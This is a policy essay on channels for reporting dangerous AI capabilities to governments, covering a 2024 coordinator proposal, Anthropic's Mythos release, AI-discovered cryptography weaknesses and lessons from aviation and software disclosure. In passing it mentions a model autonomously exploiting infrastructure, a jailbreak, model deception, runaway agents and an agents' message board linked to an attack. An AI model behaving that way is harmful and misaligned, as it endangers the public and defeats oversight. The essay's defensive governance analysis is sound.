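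The European AI Office has the widest formal powers of any recipient in the table. But taking a model off the European market wouldn't stop a company in the United States from using it internally. Arnold and Llerena point out that the EU's AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with other countries, so American officials might learn about an American model from the Commission.

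### The 2024 plan for a coordinator

O'Brien and colleagues proposed a simpler route in June 2024, after interviewing 66 experts. Anyone who found a dangerous capability would report it to one coordinator, ideally a US government office. The coordinator would sort the reports and pass the important ones to "defenders", whoever could reduce the harm. These might be CISA and the power companies for a hacking capability, or the health department and the firms that make DNA to order for a biological one.

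The plan is mainly a way to give defenders time to prepare. They can do so only while hostile actors don't know about the capability or can't get a model that has it. So the coordinator would tell only those who need to know, before the news got out.

The paper illustrates this with an imaginary case:

1. Partway through a training run, a developer's own tests show that a model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure without help.
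2. The developer reports this to the coordinator.
3. The coordinator passes the report to CISA, which leads a working group on cyber threats.
4. CISA checks the result, finds it alarming and alerts the National Security Council. The developer meanwhile tightens security around the model and restricts its use.
5. Over the following months, federal agencies and the developer use the model to find flaws in several industries so that their owners can fix them. The government also imposes security requirements on AI developers.
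6. A year later an adversary builds a similar model and attacks American infrastructure, with minimal effect.

Everyone in this story does their job, but interviewees gave many reasons why someone might not take even the second step. Companies feared that officials would leak their trade secrets or damage their reputations. Employees and contracted evaluators had signed confidentiality agreements and had no whistleblower protection. Nobody had a clear place to send a voluntary report.

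Some legal obstacles to reporting are less obvious. If a model works out a nuclear secret, the person who prompted it might face prosecution for receiving the answer. Confirming a finding can also be a crime, since the surest way to check a recipe for an illegal drug is to make the drug. These problems have persisted since the 2024 paper. Hersman (2026), who once ran the Pentagon agency that counters weapons of mass destruction, writes in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* that a developer can face civil and criminal penalties for passing on controlled weapons information, so staying silent is safer.

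The coordinator would be cheap. Kraprayoon and colleagues put its first annual budget at $8 million, of which $6 million would pay for 15 staff. They expected between 100 and 1,000 reports a year, mostly from five to ten companies. At the upper end, each employee would handle about 67 reports a year, or more than one a week, even if all 15 worked on nothing else. A week seems short for deciding whether a new model can help make a weapon, so the office would have to dismiss most reports quickly or hire more staff.

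### What became of the plan

O'Brien and colleagues organised their proposal around four gaps. Some have narrowed since, but not always in the way they suggested.

| Gap | The problem in 2024 | The position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Tests missed dangers and were hard to compare between companies | CAISI and AISI test leading models by agreement, but tests still can't rule a danger out |
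| Reporting | Finders had good reasons to keep quiet | Developers must report some incidents, and some employees have protection in California; a frightening test result is still not an incident |
| Coordination | The Commerce Department received test results but had neither the task nor the staff to distribute them | No public coordinator exists, and companies approach agencies directly |
| Defence | No agency clearly owned risks such as deception by a model | Cyber threats have owners; it is still unclear who owns a runaway agent |

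The third gap has arguably widened. The Commerce Department received test results under President Biden's 2023 order. Kraprayoon and colleagues warned that the next administration might overturn the order, and it did. As a fallback, they proposed an independent coordinator, perhaps at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, the home of CERT/CC. Outside researchers can already report AI flaws there, but a developer with an alarming test result has no particular reason to send it there.

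The fourth gap would have mattered in May 2026 if OpenAI had reported its agents' message board. CISA deals with attacks on computer systems, and nobody had attacked Hugging Face at that point. The 2024 paper predicted that some capabilities would fall outside every existing agency's remit, and proposed that the coordinator track those itself until it found an agency to take responsibility for them.

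The paper's timetable is also out of date. In its scenario, defenders had a year before an adversary caught up, but downloadable models now trail the best closed ones by only about four months. A hospital can install a security update in that time, but a power company may struggle to replace old control equipment.

### Two other designs

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose that developers send each kind of information to whoever needs it. Only governments would see details of how a company trains a model. Evidence of dangerous capabilities and near-misses would also go to independent experts and other developers.

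A developer would receive this information only if it contributed its own. That gives companies a reason to take part, but those that refuse may be the careless ones that most need the warnings. To protect contributors' reputations, the design hides their names from competitors but not from the government. Developers might also pay a deposit when they join and get it back gradually as long as they report in good faith.

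Kolt and colleagues say that a government recipient needs the security to protect secrets, the skill to understand them, the resources and authority to respond, and enough independence to respond impartially. Few of the recipients in December 2026 have all four. CAISI lacks authority over developers, and California's emergency office probably lacks the skill. The NSA has the skill and security, but it answers to an administration that has quarrelled publicly with Anthropic, so a company might doubt its impartiality.

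In July 2026, Hersman proposed an "AI Threat Fusion Center" modelled on the National Counterterrorism Center. It differs from the earlier schemes mainly in how much information it would send back to the companies. A developer can test whether its model can explain how to make a pathogen, but the intelligence agencies know which groups are trying to make one and what is holding them up. To share that intelligence, the centre would need secure premises and computers, and company staff with security clearances. Other staff could receive less sensitive versions of its findings.

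Hersman would start with biology, where no established channel exists. She cites a benchmark on which models outperformed 94% of expert virologists by 2025, but notes that it measures knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon. To win companies' trust, she would bar officials from using what companies share to punish them. This would make reporting easier, but a negligent company might protect itself by reporting early, so the rule would have to let officials use evidence they obtained elsewhere.

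Security clearances are also a practical obstacle. Hersman expects the cleared group to remain small and to consist of US citizens. Developers recruit from all over the world, so the person best able to explain a strange result might not be allowed to join the discussion.

### How Anthropic handled Mythos

In spring 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos was too good at hacking for an ordinary release. It instead began a limited release, Project Glasswing, so that defenders could find and fix flaws first. This is close to the fifth step of the 2024 scenario, except that Anthropic did the coordinator's work itself.

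That had some advantages, because Anthropic knew the model better than any agency did and could start without waiting for Congress. It also told the public that the model existed, which a secretive government office might not have done. But a company will tend to choose partners it already knows, and some of them, like Amazon, will be its customers or investors. A water company outside the group couldn't use the model to examine its own systems, even though it could read about the danger.

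Those outside received only general warnings. In June, the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) jointly told leaders to prepare for AI-enabled attacks within months, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies gave a similar warning in August about threats to hospitals, water treatment plants and others. Such warnings may help a security manager get a bigger budget, but she can't tell from them which of her systems to fix first.

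The early warning also did little to prepare the government for its next decision. Officials had known since the spring that Mythos could be dangerous, yet in June they and Anthropic had no agreed way to assess how serious the Fable 5 jailbreak was. Hersman compares this to a "pickup game" in which the two sides made up the rules as they went. A coordinator with its own testers could have checked Amazon's finding, though perhaps not within the day officials took to act.

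### The weaknesses in cryptography

The second case looks more like the 2024 plan. While testing unreleased models, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say in a joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, that they promptly told the US government. As far as the public knows, no law required them to, since the discoveries were test results.

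VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration and the companies had been talking privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing much faster than expected on the relevant mathematics. They had not broken the encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

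The NSA responded by asking the companies to pause the research. It also wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency, according to a *New York Times* account summarised in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). According to VandeHei, one fear was that China might steal the research, and it is unclear whether all the companies complied. In their joint statement, the companies say they have restricted access to the findings, tightened security and added safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks, but they do not announce a pause.

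The public learned of this in stages. Rumours spread for about ten days, and Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, thinks they frightened people far more than they should have. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, traces much of the early talk to a misreading of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had predicted that the companies were holding back "bombshells". Some of the rumours were wrong, but something was in fact being kept secret.

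On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director confirmed that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that the NSA's own notice called the discoveries "a significant threat" and that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements.

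Both could be true, because the NSA was mainly addressing people whose secrets must last for decades. An adversary can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them once it learns how, which matters more for a spy's identity than for a routine purchase. The agencies did not explain this. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they still advised businesses to change it quickly.

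Three days later the companies explained that the warning referred to their findings. They didn't name any algorithm, and they won't publish their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries. They said the weaknesses don't affect the post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. They plan to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

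The companies publish some of these findings. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how the company's researchers used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and to attack a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Publishing the results let other cryptographers check them, and it put nobody in immediate danger because neither result affected a system in use.

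Outsiders can't check the later findings. Under Kolt and colleagues' design, evidence that a model could compromise cryptographic systems would go to independent experts and participating developers as well as the government. In this case, the agencies and the companies decided between them what everyone else would be told. It is not public whether they told allied governments before 2 December, although those countries' banks and ministries use much of the same encryption.

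### Whether to slow the research

Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, argues for careful disclosure without slowing the research (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She writes that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. Cryptographers also learn which systems to trust by trying to break them, so if American researchers stop, they may know less about the weaknesses in their own systems than an adversary does.

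The joint statement cites Goldwasser with approval, which is unsurprising because the companies would rather not pause. She also co-founded Duality Technologies, an encryption company. But her main point has good evidence behind it. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months of each other, which suggests a third could find them too.

The NSA's fear of theft is reasonable as well, and its request to confine the work to a small team addresses that fear better than a full stop would. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it takes 18 months to replace the weak encryption. Every month, an adversary has a 3% chance of discovering the weaknesses itself and roughly a 2% chance of stealing them, or 5% in total. The chance that it learns of them before the replacement is complete is

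1 − 0.95¹⁸ = 0.60.

If a pause removed the risk of theft, that chance would fall to 1 − 0.97¹⁸, or 42%. Replacing the encryption in nine months without a pause would lower it to 37%, and doing both would lower it to 24%. In practice a pause would help less, because the companies already hold findings worth stealing. It would also stop them from finding the next weakness in time to warn anyone. Speeding up the replacement has neither drawback, and the government, the companies and Goldwasser's supporters can all agree on it. ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) reports that Google joined OpenAI and Anthropic in endorsing it.

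### Trusting the NSA with a warning

VandeHei writes that the NSA reviews unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. The administration has rejected or pulled back several models, which he likens to a "secret regulatory regime". He thinks the handling of the cryptography findings was smart, and considers the NSA the only federal agency with both the skill and the staff to test the best models and handle an encryption emergency. Tens of thousands of people work at its headquarters, compared with the 15 in the 2024 proposal.

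But the NSA has a conflict of interest. It protects American secrets and also reads other countries' messages, so a weakness in widely used encryption threatens the first job and helps with the second. For about five years it used a flaw in Microsoft Windows without telling the company. In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, the NSA's tool for exploiting the flaw. The following month attackers used it in WannaCry, which hit hundreds of thousands of computers in about 150 countries. The NSA had warned Microsoft shortly before the leak, and Microsoft had released a fix, but many organisations hadn't installed it.

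In the cryptography case, the agency warned the public sooner than the companies had expected. That is reassuring, but it is only one case, and the rumours had left the government little choice. If officials reject models in secret, outsiders can't tell whether they have good reasons, or whether they treat a favoured company more leniently than one that has annoyed the president. Publishing a yearly count of the models reviewed and delayed would reveal few secrets and let Congress ask better questions.

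### What pilots, programmers and a hotline can teach

Warnings in aviation also once failed to reach the right people. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood their approach instructions. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United told its own pilots but had no system for telling TWA's.

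The aviation regulator set up a reporting programme the next year, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could punish them. So in 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over handling the reports. It removes names before sharing its findings. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though accidents and crimes don't qualify. The system now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

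Protection from punishment would be easier to transfer to AI than anonymity, because there are hundreds of thousands of American pilots but only a handful of frontier developers. An office that can't punish anyone might still have heard about the agents' message board in May. But the state would have to give up some of its power to penalise a company for what it reports, and many voters would object after the Hugging Face attack.

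Software companies respond partly because they face a deadline. CERT/CC normally publishes a flaw 45 days after receiving the report, whether or not the company has fixed it. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' products, usually allows 90 days. Of the 376 flaws it reported under that rule between 2019 and 2021, the companies fixed 351, or 93%.

A dangerous capability is harder to fix by a deadline, and publishing it might do more harm than the company's delay. But a coordinator could set deadlines for its own work and for officials, such as acknowledging a report within a day and naming a responsible agency within a week. Services Australia took almost 36 hours to open OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach, and nobody outside would have noticed if it had taken a month.

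The American hotline for child sexual abuse material shows what happens when reports far outnumber the people who can investigate them. It received 36 million reports in 2023, most of them from online services. In 2024 researchers at Stanford found that police often couldn't tell which reports were urgent, because many lacked basic information about the suspect or concerned images that people had shared as jokes. By the estimates they collected, only 5% to 8% of reports led to an arrest. A company can be fined for failing to report but not for reporting too much, so it has an incentive to send doubtful cases.

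O'Brien and colleagues cite the hotline's troubles as a reason to define dangerous capabilities precisely. If the law is vague and the penalties are high, developers will overwhelm the coordinator with trivial results. They also suggest standard forms and electronic signatures for known experts, whose reports the coordinator would read first. This would save time, but it would favour people the government already listens to, such as Amazon's chief executive. The coordinator would have to keep some of its staff for reports from strangers, most of which will be false alarms.
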